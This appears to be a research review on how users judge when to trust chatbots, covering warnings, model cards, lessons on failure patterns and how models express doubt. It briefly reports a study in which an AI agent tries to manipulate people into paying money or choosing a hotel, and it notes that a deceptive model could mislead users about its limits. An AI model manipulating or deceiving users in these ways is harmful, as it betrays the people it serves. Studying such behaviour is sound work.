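The mental models approach, which researchers developed while studying hazards such as radon, starts from what people already believe about how a danger arises. A message is useful if it connects to those beliefs, corrects any that are wrong, and is relevant to a decision people have to make. With AI, people may hold the belief Dreyfuss and Raux found, that problems that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Someone who believes this will take "AI can make mistakes" to mean mistakes on hard problems. The tenant would then check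 the legal citation but trust what the chatbot said about the plug. To correct her belief, a warning would have to explain that the chatbot also fails at things a child could do, such as reading photographs.

### An experiment with health risks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether more informative warnings would help people decide when to use LLMs for health information. They recruited 500 American adults, of whom 116 saw only the standard line, "AI can make mistakes", below sample chats. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, showed a health conversation in which it occurred and explained what was wrong with the reply. In one example, a user mentions a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

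The four versions of the cards covered either general risks of LLMs or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of the mechanism, such as that an LLM generates text by probability. Everyone then saw the same five chats, with replies from GPT-5.2, and rated their trust in LLMs for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use them. The table gives the effects as d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

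| Comparison | Effect on trust | Effect on confidence about when to rely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any cards, compared with the standard line | −0.45 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Health-specific risks, compared with general ones | −0.26 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| With the mechanism, compared with without it | −0.21 (p = 0.071) | −0.06 (not significant) |

Average trust fell from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. People came to see LLMs as less competent and less honest, and became less willing to follow their advice or share personal details with them. They did not become more confident about when to rely on an LLM, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted they would. In written comments, many people said they would verify important information, but they rarely described what they would verify or how.

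Explaining that models generate text by probability had no clear effect on either measure. This is unsurprising, because models produce good and bad answers in the same way, so the explanation doesn't show which tasks are risky. A questionnaire about general trust could also miss a real benefit. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, people were wary of self-contradictory answers after a similar explanation.

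Among people who saw only the standard line, those with the lowest scores on a two-question AI literacy test trusted LLMs most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people with low scores, and raised confidence only among people with high scores. They lowered confidence most among people with a low need for cognition, meaning those who least enjoy effortful thinking.

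Zhou and colleagues see the loss of confidence as a sign that the cards confused people who lacked the knowledge or inclination to use them. It could also be an improvement, since people who know little about LLMs but feel certain when to trust them should probably be less certain. These comparisons were exploratory, and only the link between literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) remains significant after the usual correction for ten comparisons.

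Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using an LLM and using an ordinary web search for five kinds of task. The table shows how much the cards changed their preference for the LLM.

| Task | Effect on preference for the LLM (d) | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing daily life with an impairment or condition | −0.30 | 0.008 |
| Answering medical questions | −0.29 | 0.006 |
| Therapeutic support for mental health | −0.25 | 0.055 |
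| Advice on a healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | 0.441 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | 0.596 |

Companionship was the only task for which people preferred the LLM to a search, with or without the cards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value an LLM's company for its immediacy and lack of judgement, and that they notice these benefits more readily than the risks.

We can't be sure that the cards taught people to distinguish between tasks, though the results look that way. The margins of error overlap a good deal, and the researchers did not test whether the effects differed from one another. We also don't know whether LLMs are worse than a web search at the tasks where people came to view them less favourably. The search results people had in mind could include Reddit and YouTube as well as official health sites.

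The experiment measured only attitudes. Participants didn't have to decide whether to accept right or wrong answers, so the results can't show whether the fall in trust came with a better ability to tell them apart. The results also can't show the effect of the standard line on its own, because every group saw at least that line.

Some participants did not believe the cards. One complained that the AI in the examples gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used". Others drew overly broad conclusions, such as that AI cannot be trusted at all. Zhou and colleagues took the general risks from a list published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A warning is less convincing if people can see that its examples no longer fit the system they are using.

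### Model cards and system cards

Developers publish much more about their models' limits than fits in a notice under a chat box. A model card is a short, structured document about what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it falls short. Researchers proposed the format in 2018, modeling it partly on nutrition labels. A system card covers the whole product, including the software and safeguards around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) attributes the idea of system cards to Meta, which argued that many risks arise from how the parts work together.

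Many model cards leave out the model's limitations, the information that would help a user most. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in October 2022. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of the cards but the limitations section in only 17.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a completed limitations section. Of those sections, 89.2% contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production. Evaluation sections tended to give scores for a whole test, which can hide the kinds of cases a model gets wrong.

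More recent documents are longer but have a similar gap. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards and found that they often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. The cards were also hard to compare, since information about usage alone appeared under 97 different headings. The researchers then had LLMs score the public documentation of 50 models. Together, the models lost 124 of the 200 points available for reporting on hallucinations, though these scores are rough because the LLMs assigned them from search results.

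The largest companies publish much more. Mamirov and colleagues say that GPT-5's documentation covers biological risks, cybersecurity and deception, and that Claude 4.5's also includes studies of the model's inner workings and its welfare. Regulators and researchers need this material, but the tenant could read all of it without learning whether the chatbot can follow a cable in a photograph.

Most model cards are not written for ordinary users. According to *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025), their readers are often developers checking whether a model meets legal and ethical requirements. It is unclear how many ordinary users ever open one. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. People may have read the cards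 and liked what they learned, or the models may have looked more trustworthy simply because they were documented. Download counts don't show which explanation is right, or whether anyone used the models better.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a shorter, plainer card that shows every reader a summary first and gives the technical detail only on request. For example, a list of missing test settings becomes "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The sentence is clear, but the tenant could do little with it except trust the score less. In a user study for *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), which condenses the risks and benefits of an AI system, some participants found the cards too simple for a full understanding. Someone with one job to do needs a lot of detail about that job and almost none about the rest, so results she can search by task may help her more than a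 summary of any length.

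## Teaching people where an AI fails

Users who know what a chatbot tends to get wrong don't have to look anything up before giving it a task. Teaching them takes longer than showing them a warning, but a lesson can name particular kinds of task and let them practise on examples. Researchers have taught people about one model's failures, explained how LLMs work, or tried to build good habits, and their results differ a good deal.

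### Finding failures worth teaching

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues introduced a method that automates most of the work, from finding a model's errors to teaching users about them. Stringham and colleagues, who later re-examined it, divide it into four stages:

1. Researchers give a model questions with known answers and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
2. A program finds groups of similar questions on which the model often fails, and describes each group in ordinary language.
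3. Researchers turn the descriptions into advice, such as not to use the model for linear equations in one variable, and users learn the advice through practice questions.
4. Researchers test whether the users have improved.

In the second stage, Mozannar and colleagues represented each question as a list of numbers, so that similar questions lay close together, and searched for clusters where people and the model differed in accuracy. An LLM described each cluster, then revised the description using questions that seemed to fit it but lay outside the cluster.

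A failure pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and if the model fails on it often. Stringham and colleagues measure these two properties separately:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose the tenant's chatbot answers 50 requests for letters and 50 questions about plugs. It gets 49 of the letters and 30 of the plug questions right, making 21 mistakes in all. The table compares four ways of describing a group of its answers. One of them describes an invented group of five photographs taken in dim light.

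| Description | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything at all | 79 | 21 | 100% | 0.27 |
| Photographs of cables | 30 | 20 | 95% | 0.67 |
| Photographs of cables in dim light | 1 | 4 | 19% | 4.00 |
| Letters | 49 | 1 | 5% | 0.02 |

The second row is the best lesson of the four. The first amounts to "AI can make mistakes", which covers every error but also every right answer. The third is a much more reliable sign of trouble, but someone who learned only that would still accept 16 wrong plugs.

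Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three of those questions wrong. They point out that the right cut-off depends on the stakes. For the tenant, accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, so she should stop accepting answers from any group with an error ratio above 1/3, which is the same rule as her 75% threshold. If accepting a wrong dose of medicine were 200 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the cut-off would be 0.005.

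### Why teaching helped with images but not with text

After the lesson, people in Mozannar and colleagues' study classified images more accurately with help from Faster R-CNN, an image-recognition model from 2015. People who answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo did not improve. Stringham and colleagues examined each stage of the method to find out why.

To check whether the LLM's errors were too scattered to teach, the researchers sorted questions by existing labels, such as school subject. On MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exam questions that Mozannar and colleagues had used, GPT-3.5-turbo passed the 0.5 cut-off in all five maths subjects and in two health subjects, which covered 37% of its errors on health. On 4,900 school maths problems sorted by 49 curriculum standards, five standards passed the cut-off and covered 38% of its errors. GPT-3.5-turbo's errors therefore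 had patterns that could be taught. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one standard passed, and it covered 11% of the errors, so even a user who learned that pattern perfectly would have had no warning of the other 89%.

Another possibility was that the automatic descriptions were poor. Stringham and colleagues tested whether several methods could rediscover known patterns, and had an LLM rate each match from 1 to 5. The simplest method was to show GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and ask what they had in common. It averaged about 3.6 over seven tests, compared with 2.9 for Mozannar and colleagues' method. The researchers also read the descriptions themselves and found that those rated 4 were generally detailed enough, while those rated 3 often left out something essential. For abstract algebra, for example, Mozannar and colleagues' method produced "complex mathematical problem-solving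 and logical reasoning", which could describe many other areas of mathematics. Even these ratings are generous, because methods lost no points for also listing patterns that aren't real.

The third possible explanation was the measure. Mozannar and colleagues counted how often people gave the right final answer. That may not rise even when people get better at spotting the model's errors, because they still have to find the right answer themselves. Doing so is probably easier with pictures. Most people can see what is in a photograph once they have a reason to look again, but few can solve an abstract algebra problem that the model got wrong.

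### Testing the lesson again

Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the lesson with the original descriptions but asked people to predict the model's errors. Twenty participants recorded whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain for each of 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and went through the same questions again. Eighteen participants improved. The average gain was large compared with how much gains varied between people (d = 0.88, p = 0.0009), and it was larger for people without graduate training in computer science (20 percentage points) than for those with it (11 points).

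These descriptions had not raised people's accuracy in the earlier study, probably in part because of the measure it used. But it's hard to know how much of the gain came from the teaching, because there was no control group and people may have improved just by thinking about the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited through the researchers' network after a pilot with paid online workers went badly. They may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and most users would probably study the descriptions less carefully.

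The results for individual subjects raise a further doubt. The table shows how often participants made the right call on some of them.

| Kind of question | Before teaching | After teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fit none of the descriptions | 0% | 63% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
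| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Stringham and colleagues included five questions that fitted none of the descriptions, to test whether people would apply the advice too widely. The correct answer was that no description applied, which nobody could know before reading the descriptions. If these made up a quarter of the questions, they alone raised the average score by about 16 points, out of a total gain of between 11 and 20. Participants clearly learned what the lesson covered, but their predictions about the model on the remaining questions may have improved much less.

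In the last four rows of the table, people did worse after the lesson, apparently because they applied a description to questions it didn't fit. One description concerned sociology, on which the model did well, and participants seem to have also applied it to questions about moral scenarios. They predicted failure on 16 of those questions before the lesson and on only 3 afterwards. They also seem to have treated machine learning and statistics as the kind of calculation the model was bad at.

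The tenant could make the same mistake. If she learns that her chatbot misreads photographs of cables, she may reject its transcription of a photographed letter, or accept its reading of a wiring diagram because a diagram is not a photograph. A good lesson would include cases just inside and just outside the pattern, so she learns where it ends.

GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, and so are the descriptions of it that people learned in this experiment. People's mistakes in applying those descriptions are more likely to recur with newer models, because the mistakes came from how people match a new question to a general description.

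### Teaching AI in schools

Schools can't realistically rewrite their lessons for every model, so they tend to teach about chatbots in general. Two experiments with pupils show how much the form of the lesson matters.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read a longer or a shorter text about ChatGPT. The longer text, which pupils read in about four minutes, explained next-word prediction, described the main risks with screenshots of mistakes, and gave tips for using the chatbot. The pupils then worked through eight maths puzzles in October 2024 with recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

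| | Short text (17 pupils) | Longer text (19 pupils) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted right recommendations | 81% | 63% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 56% | 49% |
| d′ from these averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The fall in accepting right recommendations was statistically significant, while the fall in accepting wrong ones was not. With 36 pupils, we can't conclude that the text made their judgement worse, but it looks much more like a general warning than a lesson in where ChatGPT fails. Pupils who read it nevertheless felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. (Puppart and Aru also dropped five pupils who had rushed through the longer text, so the two groups may not have been quite comparable.)

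A longer lesson with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how LLMs produce text and why they make mistakes, then worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a good answer, try it, judge the result and revise the prompt.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers did not tell the pupils this.

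| | No workshop | Workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

All of these differences except the first were statistically significant. Pupils from the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers in a way that more closely matched the quality of the prompt. When they replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers didn't get worse, whereas other pupils who did so lost about 4 points out of 20.

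The workshop's effect on discernment is less certain than its effect on habits. d′, a measure of how well pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had already noticed. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

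The two experiments also set different problems. A pupil can compare a prompt with the exercise and see that half of the exercise is missing. But she has to do the maths to find the flaw in a plausible solution to a maths puzzle, and a general lesson on chatbots doesn't help with that. Missing information is a good subject for a general lesson because users can spot it without knowing anything about the particular model.

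A short lesson can also change what people intend to use a chatbot for. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to an animation, a set of images or no lesson. Their intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions was about 3.1 out of 5 without a lesson, 2.7 after the images and 2.4 after the animation. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change.

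This effect is more selective than that of most warnings, but people distinguished questions by their stakes, and a chatbot can be very accurate on a high-stakes question and very inaccurate on a low-stakes one. The trial also measured what people intended to ask, not whether they could tell which answers were wrong.

### Does it help to know how the system works?

Many of these lessons explain both how the AI works and where it fails, so we can't tell which part caused the effect. Two experiments focused mainly on how the AI works.

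In the game LLMimic, players act as an LLM in training. They first choose the most likely next word, then imitate model answers to questions, and finally pick whichever of two acceptable replies a scoring system rates higher. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared 141 Americans who played the game with 133 who watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to an agent built on GPT-4o that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no good reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

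Players had 42% lower odds of complying with the agent's request (p = 0.045). If half of the other group complied, for example, 37% of the players would have. Fan and colleagues found lower rates in all three situations, including the request for charity, and they acknowledge that the game seems to make people more resistant in general, whether the cause is good or bad. Participants knew that no real money was involved.

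It isn't clear that understanding the training process produced the effect. Players rated their AI literacy higher afterwards, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The game also included examples of manipulation and had players compose persuasive messages, so they may simply have learned to recognise a sales pitch. The experiment didn't test whether players could tell which of an AI's answers were wrong.

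In the second experiment, knowing more about how the AI worked seemed to backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in Montréal to write a cover letter with a tool that suggested the next sentence. Half had first watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The other half had watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how an LLM produced the suggestions and how the tool filtered them. The suggestions came from a version of GPT-3.5, and the researchers had secretly added a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five.

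People who saw the longer video understood the tool better and found it somewhat easier to use. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors (d = 0.67). The letters were otherwise about equally good.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the tool may have trusted it too much. The video's content may also have contributed. It correctly explained that the tool filtered its suggestions, which viewers could easily have taken for quality control. It also couldn't have warned them about the mistakes they saw, because the researchers had added those on purpose.

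The result also needs replicating. The researchers had predicted the opposite. In their pilot with eight people, those who knew more about the tool accepted flawed suggestions half as often as the others (11% against 22%). In the main study, 67% of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. This difference was not statistically significant, but it could have affected the number of errors in the letters.

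None of these experiments taught one group how a model works and another where it fails, then compared how well the two groups predicted its errors. Zhou and colleagues came closest when they added an explanation of the mechanism to some of their risk cards, but they measured only attitudes. On present evidence, knowing where a model fails seems more useful than knowing how it works for deciding whether to accept an answer, since next-word prediction led to both the tenant's good letters and her wrong plugs.

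An explanation is more helpful when it gives a cause close to the failure. If the tenant knows that her chatbot loses track of lines that cross, she can also predict trouble with a map of the underground. That explanation could prevent the kind of mistake people made with moral scenarios, because it helps her decide whether a new case fits the pattern. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the video on next-word prediction made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves, perhaps because it connected the mechanism to something they could see in the answers.

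### When people who know more are more overconfident

One well-known result seems to count against teaching people about AI at all. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. Participants got about 13 right, roughly three more than a comparable group without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got about 17. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

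A second study, with 452 people, included its own group working without AI and paid participants for judging their scores accurately. It found the same pattern. People who do badly on such problems without AI usually overestimate themselves the most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. This difference between weak and strong performers disappeared among participants who used AI.

This is not good evidence that lessons make people overconfident, because nobody in these studies received one. Participants rated their own AI literacy in a questionnaire after finishing the problems, and people who tend to overrate themselves will overrate both their scores and their knowledge. Other results suggest that such self-ratings are a poor guide to skill. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they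 did. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, pupils felt better informed after reading a text that did not measurably improve their judgement. When Tully and colleagues measured literacy with a multiple-choice test instead, people who knew more were less eager to use AI.

The studies also measured different abilities. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that most of Fernandes and colleagues' participants rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, and that they often just pasted in the question and took the answer. Their scores were therefore largely GPT-4o's scores, and their overestimates were partly overestimates of GPT-4o. They expected about 85% and got 65%, which is a failure of calibration. Stringham and colleagues tested whether people could pick out the questions the model would get wrong, which is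 closer to discrimination. A person can improve at that and still be too confident overall.

Technical knowledge may also have been the wrong kind for the task. To judge their scores, participants needed to know how often GPT-4o gets law school logic problems wrong, and someone can know a lot about neural networks without knowing that. HIIT quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggesting that AI literacy might be too technical to help people work well with these systems. A better test of teaching would be to show people a few dozen of the model's answers to such problems, mark the wrong ones, and then check whether their estimates improve.

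People overestimate themselves in some experiments with AI, but they underestimated themselves in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026). In that experiment, 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and every group guessed too low on average. The average guess was 0.53 questions too low in the group with AI alone and 0.93 too low in the group without AI, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

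Overconfidence can also lead people to rely on AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people. Those who overrated their own ability tended to reject AI advice that would have helped them. Koch argues that people's confidence often comes from how polished the output looks, and that AI improves the polish faster than it improves their understanding. If so, teaching people to write better prompts could make them more overconfident unless the lesson also shows them some polished answers that are wrong.

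### Letting the model do the teaching

A workshop can't anticipate everything pupils will later ask a chatbot, but the chatbot is there when they ask. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an LLM should teach its users about itself. Interpretability researchers study how AI systems arrive at their outputs, usually by inspecting the inside of a network. In the "agentic" version, the LLM itself helps over several turns of conversation. It works out what the user knows and misunderstands, offers explanations she hasn't asked for, and helps her build a better mental model of it.

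Such a chatbot might infer from the tenant's messages that she expects it to interpret photos as well as it writes. It could tell her that it often confuses one cable with another, show her some photos, and have her guess which ones it would misread. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success in a similar way, by giving people new cases and testing how well they predict the model's response.

The proposal requires a model to understand the user well, cooperate, and know its own weaknesses. Models may not meet these requirements. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the user, and they recommend other methods where safety is at stake. They also concede that models have little insight into why they do well or badly, and may not know, for example, that they handle very long inputs poorly. They hope that a person and a model could discover the weaknesses together by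 trying out cases. The next section discusses how much models know about their own abilities.

Such a method is hard to test because each conversation depends on the person, so two people who start with the same question may learn quite different things. Kim and colleagues suggest using LLMs to simulate users in early trials, then checking the results with real people. They also suggest having the model write a summary at the end, so that others can inspect what it taught.

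Their paper is an argument with imagined examples and reports no study with users. The closest precedent they mention is chess grandmasters learning new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program, but that did not involve a conversation of this kind. The tenant also can't easily check what a chatbot tells her about how well it sees images, whereas a grandmaster can test a chess idea by playing it out. Liao and Sundar found that people believed false health information more readily when a chatbot gave it in a conversational style, so a friendly but mistaken account of the chatbot's limits could do more harm than no account at all.

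In a more modest version, the developer could find failure patterns through ordinary testing, check them, and put them in the model's instructions, without relying on the model's knowledge of itself. The chatbot would then mention the problem with cables when someone uploads a photograph of cables. Stringham and colleagues' participants had trouble deciding whether a description applied, and this approach would solve that problem too if the model was better at matching cases than they were.

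### How long a lesson lasts

A lesson about a model's failures can stop being useful when the model changes. Suppose the tenant has learned to reject every answer about plugs. Under her usual scoring, she gains one point for accepting a right answer and loses three for accepting a wrong one. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, rejecting 50 such answers saves her from losing 30 points. If a new version is right 95% of the time, accepting all 50 would gain her about 40 points, so she now misses out on more than the lesson used to save. The lesson stops helping once the chatbot's accuracy passes 75%.

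Such jumps have happened, for example on picture tasks between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Rismani and colleagues conclude that a single lesson at the start is not enough, and that systems should keep updating users as they work.

Patterns also get harder to find as models improve. When a model gets 98% of 1,000 test questions right, researchers have only 20 errors to study, and a pattern that covers 11% of those errors accounts for only about two. Stringham and colleagues note that for very accurate models, researchers may have to accept patterns with low error ratios. Users would then have to learn about kinds of task on which the model is still usually right, and rejecting all of its answers on those tasks would make sense only when mistakes have serious consequences.

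Habits should last longer than lists of failures. A pupil who learns to check that a prompt contains everything the chatbot needs can use that skill with any model, although it may matter less if newer models ask for missing information. But no one has shown that the habits persist. Clerc and colleagues tested for them after two days, and most of the other experiments tested people within the same session. None of the experiments replaced the model after the lesson to see whether people would notice their knowledge was out of date.

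The tenant could find out by keeping some photographs of cables she has traced by hand and testing each new version on them. One correct answer would be weak evidence. A chatbot that is right 75% of the time has a 24% chance of getting five photographs in a row right, but only a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. If the new version gets all ten right, she has fairly good grounds to start trusting it with plugs, at least for photographs like the ones she kept.

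## How an AI expresses doubt and reports its own limits

The tenant wouldn't need to remember any failure patterns if her chatbot marked the answers she should doubt. Instead of just naming a plug, it could have written, "I'm not sure, because the cables cross behind the desk." Unlike a fixed warning, which appears every time, this doubt can appear with the answer about the plug and not with the letter. It helps her only if it appears mostly on wrong answers and she takes it into account.

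### From a probability to a decision

An LLM assigns probabilities to possible words as it writes. Developers can use these, or simply ask the model, to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. The estimate then has to become words or a displayed score, the words have to affect the user's confidence, and her confidence has to affect what she does. Information can get lost at every stage, as in this invented case:

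| Stage | What happens with the plug | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's confidence | The model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right | The estimate may be too high, or no lower for wrong answers than for right ones |
| Words or a score | It writes, "It's probably the plug on the left" | The wording may be equally confident whatever the estimate is |
| The user's confidence | The tenant takes "probably" to mean 80% | People read the same word differently, and length or polish may sway them |
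| The decision | She needs 75%, so she pulls the plug | A doubt that leaves her above her threshold changes nothing |

Here the chatbot had a good estimate and wrote an honest sentence, but the tenant still acted on an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong. She would have left the plug alone if she had seen the figure.

Kim, Liao and colleagues point out in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024) that a model's probability of producing a particular text can differ from the chance that the text is correct, which is what users may have in mind. For example, a model may divide its probability between "the left plug" and "the one on the left", although both mean the same thing.

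Putting the estimate into words is difficult too. Kim and colleagues cite research in which LLMs often used phrases such as "Obviously" and "I'm not sure, but", and these phrases were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Other researchers taught GPT-3 to express its confidence, but it remained poorly calibrated, especially when it expressed high certainty. Numbers are more precise, but even experts often misread them. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) that studies also disagree on what counts as high confidence, with some treating 75% as high and others as medium.

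### How well a model can tell when it is wrong

Researchers often measure a model's discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model whose confidence is unrelated to accuracy scores 0.5, and a model that is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones scores 1.

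*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published figures for factual questions, most of which lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper accepts that researchers have often obtained well-calibrated confidence from LLMs, but argues that this mainly shows the models can estimate their average error rate, not that they can tell which answers are wrong.

An AUC in that range is less useful than it sounds. In the paper's example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its right answers. That share depends heavily on the AUC. If confidence follows the two bell curves of signal detection theory, the model would have to withhold about 46% of its right answers at an AUC of 0.85, about 67% at 0.80, and about 96% at 0.70.

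Developers therefore have a reason to let models answer, and the paper finds that most leading models rarely refuse and so make many false statements. Expressing doubt is more useful to the user than refusing, because she still gets the answer and can decide how much confidence she needs before acting on it. The tenant might ignore an answer about a plug given with 60% confidence but act on one with the same confidence about which film to watch.

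The reviewed figures come from factual questions, so they don't measure whether a model's confidence drops when it misreads a photograph. That matters more to the tenant than how well the model judges its answers to trivia.

### Predicting success before starting

It would be even more useful to know that a model will fail at a task before assigning it. To test whether models can predict this, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks.

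Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was the exception. Its more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing the two, although most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

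In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model gained $1 for solving a task it accepted, lost $1 for failing, and got nothing if it declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting or declining every contract, and $0.50 per contract by accepting only the tasks it could solve. The models could see the results of their earlier contracts.

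All the models remained overconfident, predicting success more than half the time even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions and went on earning about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its AUC, a measure of sensitivity in signal detection terms, didn't improve. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing, so the model must already have had some ability to tell which tasks it would fail, and it used this ability better once it adopted a more cautious criterion.

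Given their own estimates, the models' decisions were roughly rational. They earned less than they could have because the estimates were too high.

Barkan and colleagues gave ten models longer jobs, fixing faults in real software, and asked them after each step to predict whether they would succeed. Only four were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at these predictions than models that didn't.

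The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced. In the experiments on short tasks, the researchers switched off reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before predicting whether it would succeed. Barkan and colleagues expect calibration could improve quickly in later models. But the GPT and Llama results show that self-prediction doesn't automatically improve when a model gets better at the work, so a higher score on a programming test is no evidence that a model can predict its own failures.

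### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A model may have useful information about its errors that never reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, measures this loss by comparing the model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them.

The comparison needs two measures, and AUC serves for discrimination. For calibration, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

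ECE = Σ (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share right in the group − average confidence in the group|

The calibration gap is the calibration error of people's confidence minus that of the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the AUC for the model's confidence minus the AUC for people's confidence.

Suppose the tenant's chatbot writes 50 letters and names 50 plugs, and its internal confidence matches its accuracy, which is 98% for letters and 60% for plugs. All the answers are equally fluent, so the tenant is 95% confident in each. A general warning then lowers her confidence to 79% for every answer, which happens to be the chatbot's average accuracy.

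| | Chatbot | Tenant before the warning | Tenant after the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in letters | 98% | 95% | 79% |
| Confidence in plugs | 60% | 95% | 79% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The warning closes the calibration gap completely and leaves the discrimination gap at 0.29.

In the experiments, people saw answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

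Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that expressed different degrees of confidence, and selected people's ratings of the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, the calibration gap was smaller for all three models than with default explanations, though people's calibration error was still generally larger than the models'. The discrimination gap also narrowed. The evidence for this was very strong in two of the three experiments, where the data were over 100 times as likely if the gap had changed as if it had not (a Bayes factor above 100). In the third, the Bayes factor was 6.48.

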